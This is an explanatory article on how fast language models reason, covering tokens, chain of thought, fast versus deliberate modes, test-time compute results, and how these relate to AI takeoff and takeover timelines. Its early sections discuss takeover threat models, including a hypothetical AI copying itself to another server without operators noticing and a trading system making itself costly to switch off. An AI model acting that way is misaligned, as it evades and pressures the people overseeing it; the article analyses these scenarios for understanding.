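# How fast AI systems reason, and how long an AI takeover would take

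## The different speeds in the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips that complete an elementary operation in about a billionth of a second, while a nerve cell in the human brain rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to this gap in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, he described digital components as ten million times as fast as neurons, and the signals between them as about two million times as fast as those between neurons. These figures raise the question of whether an AI could decide to seize control of the world, and do it, before anyone noticed, much as the computer Skynet does in the *Terminator* films.

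The question conflates four durations. The first is the time an AI system takes to produce an answer. The second is the time it takes to reach a strategic conclusion, meaning a judgement about what to do to reach a goal, given what other actors can do in response. The third is the time takeoff would take, as AI rises from about human level to far above it. The fourth is the time a takeover would take, in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse. Chip speed most directly affects the first duration. People disagree about how much it affects the other three.

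### Tokens, passes and agents

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple processing nodes, with information flowing from each layer to the next. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between nodes, and its first and largest stage takes weeks or months. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to plan a trip. How fast a model thinks means its speed during inference, while training time affects how fast models improve.

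A language model handles text in tokens. A token can be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives nearly the same ratio for Gemini models, 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens.

To produce a token, the model runs its input through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Each pass takes billions of elementary operations, so it takes much longer than the nanoseconds a chip needs for one operation. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again to get the next one. A page of 300 words needs about 400 passes, which normally have to happen in order because each depends on the token before it. A model's serial speed is the number of these dependent steps that one copy completes per second.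 A data centre can run many copies in parallel, and its throughput is their combined output per second. Adding copies raises the throughput but doesn't change each copy's serial speed.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "reasoning systems" for models that write a good deal of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Their example is a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube, because a sugar cube looks dark in a cup of coffee. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The better answer used more tokens and therefore took more time. Answering with little or no chain of thought is the fast mode of reasoning, and answering after a long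 one is the deliberate mode. A user cannot always tell from the length of a reply how much the model deliberated, since OpenAI's models produce reasoning tokens that the company bills for but does not show as part of the answer.

An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. Bengio and colleagues mention Manus, which can search the web, develop software and buy things online. An agent spends part of its time generating tokens and part waiting for its tools. When it loads a web page or runs a program, it usually needs the result before it can choose the next step, and a faster model doesn't make the page load sooner.

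### Four durations and a date

The time to an answer is measured from when the input arrives to when the model produces the last token. For a model without tools, it is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds each one takes.

Any chatbot can produce the sentence "copy the model to another server" in a moment, but that is a strategic conclusion only if the system has reason to expect that the copy would run, that the operators would not notice the transfer, and that the copy would still be useful if they later did. A model may have learned some of this in training. An agent would have to find out the rest, and some of it, such as how a particular security team behaves at night, may not be written down anywhere.

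Takeoff concerns the systems themselves. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports that Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. Superintelligence here means an intellect far beyond the best humans in virtually every field. He classed a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. His equation for the pace divides the effort going into improvement by the difficulty of improving.

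Other authors use the same words for different lengths of time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, contrasts Bostrom's scheme with one that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Christiano defined takeoff by economic growth, calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes roughly two decades, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history, and it could fit within the few years that Bostrom calls moderate.

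The two measures can also diverge. Sarma and colleagues separate takeoff from diffusion, the speed at which new capabilities spread through the economy, and they point out that capability could rise quickly inside a laboratory while little changed outside it. Outsiders would then see very little until the company deployed the system. So a takeoff might happen "before anyone noticed", but a takeoff alone doesn't take control of anything away from humans.

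Nine years before the RAND report, its lead author made a related point in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017). He argued that takeoff speed is the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, and that people mistake it for the rate at which the world around them changes. He blamed the phrase "intelligence explosion", which brings to mind a nuclear chain reaction and the destruction that follows. He also argued that if designers had given the systems the right goals, a takeoff of minutes, hours or days would disrupt society less than a gradual one, because more capable systems would act with more care and insight. His distinction between a change in the machines and a change in the world holds even if the designers get the goals wrong.

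Christiano gave the clearest recent definition of takeover in Toronto on 9 November 2026 (date from Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026), in the first of three public talks called the Hinton Lectures. In the text that 80,000 Hours published, a takeover is a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots" on Earth. The definition also requires that anyone who wanted to stop them, whether a member of the audience or Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military.

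Christiano defines an end state here but doesn't specify how it comes about. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) narrowed the definition somewhat by describing AI that has overpowered governments, which suggests a fight. Christiano's own wording would also cover a takeover that nobody resisted in time. Bengio and colleagues use a separate term, passive loss of control, for cases in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that their control erodes. Such a case could meet Christiano's definition if the systems had goals of their own and nobody could overrule them any longer. This could take decades, with no single event that looked like an attack.

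Timing a takeover therefore requires choosing a starting point as well as an end point. The start could be the first openly hostile act, the first covert preparation, or the moment a system settles on the plan. A takeover that lasts one night by the first measure could last a year by the others, so two people who agree on every event in a scenario can still disagree about how long it took.

A takeover also doesn't strictly require a takeoff. A participant in the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 6* imagined a stock-trading system with no great general intelligence that arranged its investments so that many powerful institutions would profit if it stayed on and be ruined if it were switched off. Its influence would grow with its share of the economy. The example is only a sketch, but it shows why an estimate of when or how fast superintelligence will arrive is not automatically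 an estimate of when or how fast people will lose control. A takeoff could also happen without a takeover, if systems far above human level keep doing what people ask.

All four durations are different from the dates on which they might begin, which forecasters call "timelines". Sarma and colleagues note that human-level AI could arrive soon and then improve gradually. They think that even *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario with early arrival dates, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. A three-day takeoff could also be forty years away. When Christiano speaks of a high risk of takeover within three years, the three years are the period in which a takeover might happen. The takeover itself could last an evening or most of that period.

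### A fast mind in a slow world

Bostrom calls the kind of AI in the opening question a speed superintelligence. Following Bostrom's book, Pablo defines the term in *Speed superintelligence* as any system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works many times faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation simulates a human brain in enough detail to think as the original did.

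*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage in which Bostrom works out the idea. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound. An afternoon of four or five hours at the lower speed equals about five years of thinking without sleep, and eight hours at the higher speed equals a little over nine hundred years.

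Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of an observer running at ten thousand times normal speed. To the observer, the cup drifts towards the carpet for several hours (though a one-metre fall would seem to take only about an hour and a quarter), leaving time to read a couple of scientific papers, take a nap and order a replacement. Bostrom doesn't discuss the delivery, but if the new cup arrives the next day, the fast mind will have waited some twenty-seven years by its own reckoning. The speed-up gives the mind more time to think before each event but doesn't make the events happen sooner. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might cope with this in part by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

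He distinguished two further forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do at all. The difference between having a faster mind and having more minds corresponds to the difference between serial speed and throughput. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would have the answer in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Organisations can also be slower than their members. If somebody steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, a shop assistant can react at normal human speed, but the company may take months to rethink its procedures. Whether a large population of AI agents would behave more like one fast mind or more like a company is a separate question from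 how fast each agent runs.

### From tokens to takeover

A rough estimate of the time needed to think through a plan is the seconds per token times the tokens per conclusion times the conclusions per plan. The estimate for the whole undertaking adds the time spent waiting for outside events, such as a file copying, a payment clearing, a person replying or a factory delivering.

Suppose, for illustration, that a token takes a hundredth of a second, a conclusion takes 100,000 tokens and a plan takes 50 conclusions. Each conclusion then takes about 17 minutes, and the plan takes about 14 hours of thinking. If the rest of the plan happens over computer networks and takes two hours, the total is about 16 hours, and a model ten times as fast would cut it to about three and a half. If the plan has to wait 90 days for machinery, the faster model saves only about half a day. The writer Kevin Kelly,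 whose view appears in *Superintelligence 6*, has a similar expectation for technological progress in general. He thinks faster thought would not speed it up very much, because slower processes would soon become the bottleneck.

The sum is simpler than a real plan would be. Many copies of a model can work at once on conclusions that do not depend on each other, which shortens the thinking. Thinking and waiting also alternate, since an agent often cannot settle the next step until it has seen the result of the last one. A takeoff in the middle of the plan would change the terms of the sum, because a more capable system might need fewer tokens to reach a conclusion or find a route with less waiting. People may also respond. If an operator cuts off a server or a bank freezes an account, the system will need to reach new conclusions, though it cannot know in advance how many, and will probably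 have to wait longer.

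## How a model answers at once and how it deliberates

The same model can answer one question with a single token and write several thousand tokens before answering the next. The two replies differ in how many times the model runs and in what text it takes as input each time.

### One pass through the layers

Given the prompt "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?", software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which also encodes the token's position. The first layer updates all the lists at the same time. Attention lets each position take in information from earlier ones, so the list at "Frankenstein" can come to reflect that the question concerns the book's author. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token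 in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token, perhaps "Mary".

Each layer processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so a 1,000-token prompt needs only one pass, but the model generates a reply one token at a time, so a 1,000-token reply needs 1,000 passes. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key-value cache (KV cache) reduces the computation in the later passes. For every token so far, each layer stores the keys and values, the two sets of numbers that attention uses. The model then has to process only the newest token at each step, and the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

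In the fast mode, the reply ends soon after this point. A yes-or-no answer or a choice between A and B takes only one pass.

To answer the *Frankenstein* question, the model has to get from the novel to Mary Shelley and from her to her mother, though its reply never mentions Shelley. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) traced how trained models handle chains of up to four such facts. Tampering with the entity at the end of the first link had its strongest effect in the first layer, while tampering with the next entity mattered mainly in the second and third layers. The models were looking up one fact after another as the input moved through the network.

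A pass can therefore contain some reasoning, but only a limited number of steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each layer uses only the results of the layer below, so information can go through at most as many steps as the model has layers. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but adds no layers.

### Writing, rereading and revising

In the deliberate mode, the first tokens are working notes. If the question is which weekday falls 100 days after a Tuesday, the model might first write that 100 days is about 15 weeks, then that 15 weeks is 105 days, which is too many. It might then write that 14 weeks is 98 days, which leaves two, and that two days after Tuesday is Thursday. Each token is added to the text, and its keys and values are added to the cache, so later passes can use "98" as readily as anything in the original question.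 The model cannot erase the false start about 15 weeks, so it can only add a correction, and later passes process both.

*HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses probability notation to describe the difference between answering at once and deliberating. In what it calls non-thinking mode, the model draws a response r from p(r | q), the probability of each response given the question q. In thinking mode, it first draws a chain of thought c from p(c | q) and then the response from p(r | c, q). In each case, p stands for the same network with the same weights.

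Researchers have disputed whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer. He and colleagues let open-weight models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler text and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points across four models. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, it fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students. Some of the loss may come from the interruption itself, since these models rarely have to answer that way.

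Two other manipulations help to show where the answer comes from. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its individual tokens did as much damage as erasing it. Sentence order may still have mattered while the model was writing, but by the end some sentence usually states the answer, and the model can find it in one pass wherever it is. He and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-32B's chains on the AIME problems after a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. Accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%, just below the share of shortened chains that already contained the answer (16%, 38% and 68%). On most of these problems, then, the model reached the answer along the way rather than starting with one and writing a justification for it.

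### Training on problems that a program can check

Developers teach models to deliberate largely through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the variant "with verifiable rewards". The developer collects problems with known answers, and the model attempts each one several times. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the correct one, so nobody has to grade the steps in between.

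A widely used version scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. It takes the attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, as *ADaPT* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out. If two of eight attempts succeed and a success earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

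Habits such as rechecking a sum or abandoning a bad approach can spread this way without anyone writing a rule for them, because attempts that contain them reach the right answer more often. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) describes the search that models learn as imprecise and their responses as long and redundant. The scoring probably contributes to this, since pointless tokens in a correct attempt earn the same score as useful ones. Chung and colleagues divided the task into a quick answer within a strict token limit, a check of that answer, a slower refinement and a short summary. This raised the average accuracy of one small model from 45.9% to 51.0%.

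The method depends on being able to check answers. A program can do this for mathematics and programming problems, but it cannot immediately check whether a government would react to a cyberattack as a model predicts. For strategic conclusions, a developer has to hope that the reasoning habits learned on those problems carry over, or find another source of reward.

### Ten pointers and a fixed number of layers

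Training can change what a model writes, but it cannot give a pass more layers than the network has. A puzzle shows why this limit matters. Each of 1,000 numbered boxes contains a slip of paper with the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 7 and follow the slips from box to box for ten moves.

A model that writes out its steps needs only one lookup per pass. It writes that 7 leads to 412, that 412 leads to 88, and so on to the tenth box. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of tokens needed for this kind of task grows with the number of moves, not with the size of the list, so 10,000 boxes would not require a longer chain.

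A model that answers at once has to make all ten moves in one pass. At one move per layer, that takes ten layers, and large models have dozens. The model can use fewer layers if it works on all the boxes at once. In the first round, it looks up, for each box, where the next box leads, which gives every box's destination two moves ahead. Further rounds extend this to four moves, then eight, then sixteen, so ten moves take about four rounds and a thousand take about ten. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved for a closely related task that the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The transformers they trained (the network design behind nearly all large language models) arrived at a similar solution.

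So ten pointers need not defeat a fast answer. The argument for written steps concerns what happens as problems grow while the network stays the same size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens, depending on how many steps it may write:

- With no written steps, it can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If some widely believed conjectures hold, this rules out telling whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. It also rules out tracking every finite-state machine, a device that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads symbols.
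- With a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n (about 20 for a million tokens), it gains very little. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can track any finite-state machine. With steps proportional to the square of n, it can solve the street-map problem.
- With a number of steps that may grow as any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in "polynomial time", the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.

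The core of the proof is a simulation of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can reproduce each step by writing one token, with the text serving as the tape.

The limits on transformers without written steps rely on unproved conjectures, but *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) later proved a gap without relying on any. For any number of layers L, a one-layer transformer with a chain of thought can apply L functions in sequence using few parameters, whereas an L-layer transformer without a chain needs vastly more. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that no chain length is enough for every problem. If r is at least the size of the input, a model allowed about r to the power 1.01 steps can solve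 problems that it cannot solve in about r steps, and the same holds for any exponent above 1.

These theorems describe idealised transformers and show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't establish whether a particular model can answer a particular question in one pass.

For their main test, he and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that amounts to following an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and naming its final orientation. In a single pass, models with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, so each doubling of the layers roughly quadrupled the reach. Models that wrote down every intermediate orientation were right every time on lists of up to 128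 rotations. When the researchers erased these notes, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for pure guessing. Models that wrote down only every second or every fourth orientation did no better than models that wrote down none.

In the same experiments, training missed a solution that exists for another puzzle of this type. A network of fixed depth can in principle solve that puzzle every time, but the models trained without notes were right only 25% of the time on the longest lists.

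Theorists also disagree about what limits a pass. In the circuit picture, counting is easy because one layer can tally the whole input. Tomlinson and colleagues assume instead that only a little information can travel from one part of the text to another in each pass. Even deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros then takes a number of written tokens proportional to the string's length. They gave this task and two others to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input, as their theory predicts. This is weak evidence that the tokens were necessary, because the models they tested often wrote far more than the proven minimum.

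He and colleagues proved that on strongly sequential tasks, no fixed-depth computation can produce a successful model's chain of thought, even approximately. The tokens have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the problem. Such a chain can't be divided among extra copies of the model, and no training method can shorten it to a handful of tokens, so the time it takes depends on serial speed. It is unknown how much of strategic planning is strongly sequential. He and colleagues could calculate the best possible one-pass accuracy for their rotation puzzles, but not for competition mathematics, and planning is much less well defined than either.

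### What sets the mode

The simplest way to set how long a model deliberates on a question is to let the user choose, through a reasoning effort setting. Kim and colleagues mention models that let the user turn the chain of thought off, and the Qwen3 models also accept a limit on the number of tokens. Even a model without an off switch will often skip deliberation if the software gives it an empty chain of thought that looks finished.

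A router is a separate component that sends easy questions to a quick model and hard ones to a slow one, so the user doesn't choose between them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with a router by Xu and colleagues. In that router, a small model answers first and passes the question to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 only if its answer is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 then has to process the whole prompt from the beginning.

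Xing and colleagues avoid that by using the KV cache, which the model has already produced in reading the prompt and which contains a numerical digest of the question. A small added network turns this digest into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. To train the scorer, they had the model try each practice problem in both modes. A problem scored 0 if the fast answer was right and short, 25 if it was right but long, 75 if only the deliberate answer was right, and 100 if both were wrong. A score above a threshold starts the deliberate mode. One version of the system decides once, at the start. The other recalculates the score as the model writes, and can break off a chain of thought or start one in the middle of an answer.

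The results for Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500 and on the school-level word problems of GSM8K, were as follows.

| Mode | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 56.8% | 616 | 90.4% | 211 |
| Always deliberate | 61.0% | 4,150 | 93.3% | 1,632 |
| Score checked once | 60.4% | 3,963 | 91.4% | 554 |
| Score rechecked while writing | 57.8% | 727 | 89.2% | 273 |

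Xing and colleagues emphasise the fall from 4,150 tokens to 727 on MATH-500, but accuracy also fell by 3.2 points. Deliberation had gained only 4.2 points over the fast mode, so the system lost about three quarters of that gain. On GSM8K it did slightly worse than a model that never deliberated, and used more tokens. These results came from the best settings the researchers found. The version that checked once kept most of the accuracy on MATH-500 but saved almost no tokens. It seems hard to judge in advance how much thought a problem needs.

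Wu and colleagues automated an easier decision. Their system is a reward model, which judges which of two replies is better so that developers can use the verdicts to train other models. It first reads both replies and gives its verdict, A or B, as a single token. This took 47 milliseconds with a network of 4 billion parameters and 117 milliseconds with one of 8 billion. A deliberate verdict took 21 and 27 seconds respectively, about 460 and 230 times as long. The system deliberates only if the probabilities of A and B are close and too much probability has gone to irrelevant tokens. The software then adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the same network continues from its existing cache.

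With the larger network, 39% of 14,632 verdicts ended at the fast stage, and accuracy matched that of deliberating every time. Because most cases still required deliberation, the average time fell only from 26 seconds to 19. The fast stage let through 214 wrong verdicts, of which deliberation would have corrected 64. A confidence threshold cannot catch these errors, because the model gave the wrong verdicts high probabilities.

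A developer can also train the model to choose between answering at once and deliberating. In Li and colleagues' system, the first token of the reply selects the mode, and training rewards choosing deliberation to the extent that fast answers to that kind of problem are unreliable or clearly worse. The reward for brevity applies only to this token. Applying it to the whole reply, as earlier systems did, would put long but correct reasoning at a disadvantage. After training, a user can make the model deliberate more or less often by adjusting the probability of the deliberation token. Across seven benchmarks, the larger of their two models averaged 57.9% with 423 tokens when it always answered fast, 63.7% with 1,569 when it always deliberated, and 62.7% with 1,031 when it chose for itself.

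Shim and colleagues also train how long the model deliberates. A correct answer without deliberation earns a full efficiency bonus. If the model deliberates first, the bonus shrinks with every token, and faster on problems that a reference copy of the model usually solves. When the chain of thought is as long as the reference copy's average, about 41% of the bonus remains on a problem the copy always solves, and about 91% on one it solves a tenth of the time. The training redistributed effort across problems. The trained model used 28% fewer tokens than the original model on the 2024 AIME, but 78% more on a set of easier problems.

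### The comparison with System 1 and System 2

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is quick, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is slow and effortful. AI researchers have borrowed the idea widely. Wu, Shim, Li, Chung and their colleagues all appeal to it or to the "dual process" theory behind it. He and colleagues discuss a commercial one-pass model that its maker calls a "System One" model.

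The comparison with human thinking is partly right. A model's fast answers take little computation and do well on familiar cases, and the two modes make different mistakes. On JudgeBench, a difficult test of 700 comparisons, Wu and colleagues found 180 cases in which only the deliberate verdict was right and 127 in which only the fast one was. People, too, can talk themselves out of a correct first impression.

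In the systems that Wu and Li and their colleagues built, one network with one set of weights both answers at once and deliberates, and a single token switches between the two modes. The comparison is therefore misleading if it suggests two separate mechanisms. Deliberation is also made of fast passes. Each token in a chain of thought comes from the same kind of pass as an immediate answer, but with more text to process, and the final answer comes from one more pass over the finished chain.

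Chung and colleagues conclude from their experiments that intuition and deliberation are distinct, complementary systems that benefit from separate training. Wu and colleagues' results support "complementary" better than "distinct". Training their models to deliberate barely changed their fast accuracy, which suggests the two modes are partly independent. But teaching the smaller model to make fast judgements before teaching it to deliberate raised its deliberate accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.1% to 69.4%, so the model was using what it had learned in the fast mode when it deliberated.

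The difference between the modes is also a matter of degree. Kim and colleagues note that a "non-thinking" reply can still contain a step-by-step solution, and Chung and colleagues count anything under about 1,000 tokens as fast thinking for one of their models. When Li and colleagues forced their larger model to answer fast, it averaged 1,201 tokens on the hard questions of the 2024 AIME, about three times the 385 it averaged when forced to deliberate on easy common-sense questions.

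Some designs fit neither category. Kim and colleagues built a network that reads the question once and adjusts a tiny part of a model's weights to suit it (about 90,000 of 600 million in one case). The model then writes a short solution without first producing a chain of thought, which the adjustment partly replaces.

A model that writes no notes may still be reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what models can do when they are not allowed to write out any reasoning before answering. They gave 14 models questions from 43 benchmarks and estimated how long each question takes a person. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this span has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The estimate is rough. The 95% range for the doubling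 time runs from 167 to 691 days, another AI model supplied some of the human times, and some of the questions test recall more than reasoning. Ward and colleagues still regard the estimate as a lower bound, because models that normally write out their reasoning may do unusually badly when they must answer at once.

Even meaningless text in a prompt can help a model solve problems. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt included filler such as a row of numbers. The filler contains no intermediate results, so the model can't use it as notes. He and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra positions, which give each layer more room to work on parts of a problem in parallel. If they are right, filler should help with problems that split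 into independent parts, but not with those that need a long sequence of dependent steps.

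## What longer thinking buys, and where it stops helping

A model usually answers hard questions more accurately when it thinks longer, but each further gain takes longer than the last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the pattern as accuracy ≈ a · log(tokens) + b, and credits it to experiments that Snell and colleagues published in 2024. Under this rule, accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time the model writes ten times as many tokens.

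Suppose that a model gets half of a set of hard questions right after 1,000 tokens, that each tenfold increase in tokens adds ten percentage points, and that each token takes a hundredth of a second. The model then needs 10 seconds per question to reach 50%, 100 seconds for 60%, about 17 minutes for 70%, nearly three hours for 80% and 28 hours for 90%. Going from 80% to 90% adds 25 hours per question, compared with a minute and a half for going from 50% to 60%.

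*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites DeepSeek's figures for a recent model, V4.1-Flash. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On the 2026 AIME, an answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400, which would take 46 and 114 seconds respectively at the speed assumed above. Further 2.5-fold increases in tokens can't keep adding nine points each, because the third would take the average past 100%.

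*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) extends the curve to much larger token budgets. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than benchmarks normally allow. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
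|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

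TerminalBench looks flat only because its budget grew by little more than a third. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems. The budgets also include text that the model rereads at each step, so they do not convert directly into thinking time.

Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved harder problems, and solved them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. Larger size alone may not reduce token use. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers one model family and found little evidence that its larger models need fewer tokens.

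### Which questions gain

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) measures how much models gain from thinking longer on problems that require little specialist knowledge. Its benchmark, the Grounded Integration Measure, has 820 original problems, each of which took its writers about 11 hours. One presents a letter dated 4 October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. The researchers kept all the problems private until they had tested the models, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Five AI judges graded the replies, most of which could earn partial credit against a list of separate criteria.

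The researchers then fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates each problem's difficulty and each system's ability. On the resulting scale, about three units separate the weakest system from the strongest. Going from low to high thinking added 0.92 units for Claude 4.6 Opus and between 0.62 and 0.88 for five other models, so the setting could matter as much as the choice of model. The gains almost disappeared near the highest settings. GPT 5.4 Pro gained 0.012 units going from high to extra-high, well within the margin of error.

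Spatial and intuitive problems gained most from the step between low and medium thinking (0.42 units), but only 0.12 or 0.13 from the step to high. Logical problems gained 0.31 and then 0.26. Questions about world knowledge were among those that gained least from the step to high. A little thinking seems to be enough for some kinds of problem, while others continue to benefit from more. Each company defines its own levels, which don't correspond to fixed numbers of tokens, so the two steps may not be equally long.

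Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, offer an explanation for the weak gains on knowledge. In their study, which the AAAI conference published in March 2026, 15 open models answered the same questions in a fast and a slow mode. The difference in accuracy has two parts:

gain from thinking = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, thinking corrected 10.2% of Phi 14B's answers and changed 4.2% from right to wrong, raising its accuracy from 78.1% to 84.1%. For the much smaller Qwen 1.5B, thinking corrected 13.8% of answers but changed 17.7% from right to wrong, so the model was less accurate than when it answered at once. Averaged over all 15 models, thinking added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in psychology and sociology, and lowered accuracy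 by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues argue that a model cannot deduce a fact it lacks, and that further thought gives it more chances to abandon a correct guess.

They treat fast accuracy as a measure of knowledge and the gain from thinking as a measure of reasoning. But a single pass can contain some reasoning, so fast accuracy doesn't measure knowledge alone. Their results also suggest that the losses depend on training. QwQ 32B, which its developers trained to reason at length, gained in 12 of 13 subjects, including 10.5 points in law. Qwen 32B, an ordinary model of the same size, lost 2.3 points in law.

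### Answering without written reasoning

Going from no thinking to some thinking can help more than any further increase. Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 on Patel and colleagues' scale with thinking off and +0.17 with medium thinking. That gain of about one unit is larger than any they found between low and high thinking.

Even a two-step question can be hard for a model that has to answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes what may be the simplest test of this. The text gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Even after training on a trillion tokens, the best models, with 8 billion parameters, were right only about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared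 when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. These models had received only general training, whereas the networks in the previous section that followed chains of four facts had trained on such chains.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain all such failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models knew both facts but failed to combine them. In some cases the model found the intermediate fact, but its later layers often didn't use it. Frontier models are much better at silent reasoning. Without notes, GPT-5.5 completed tasks that take a person three minutes, though that is still a short stretch of planning.

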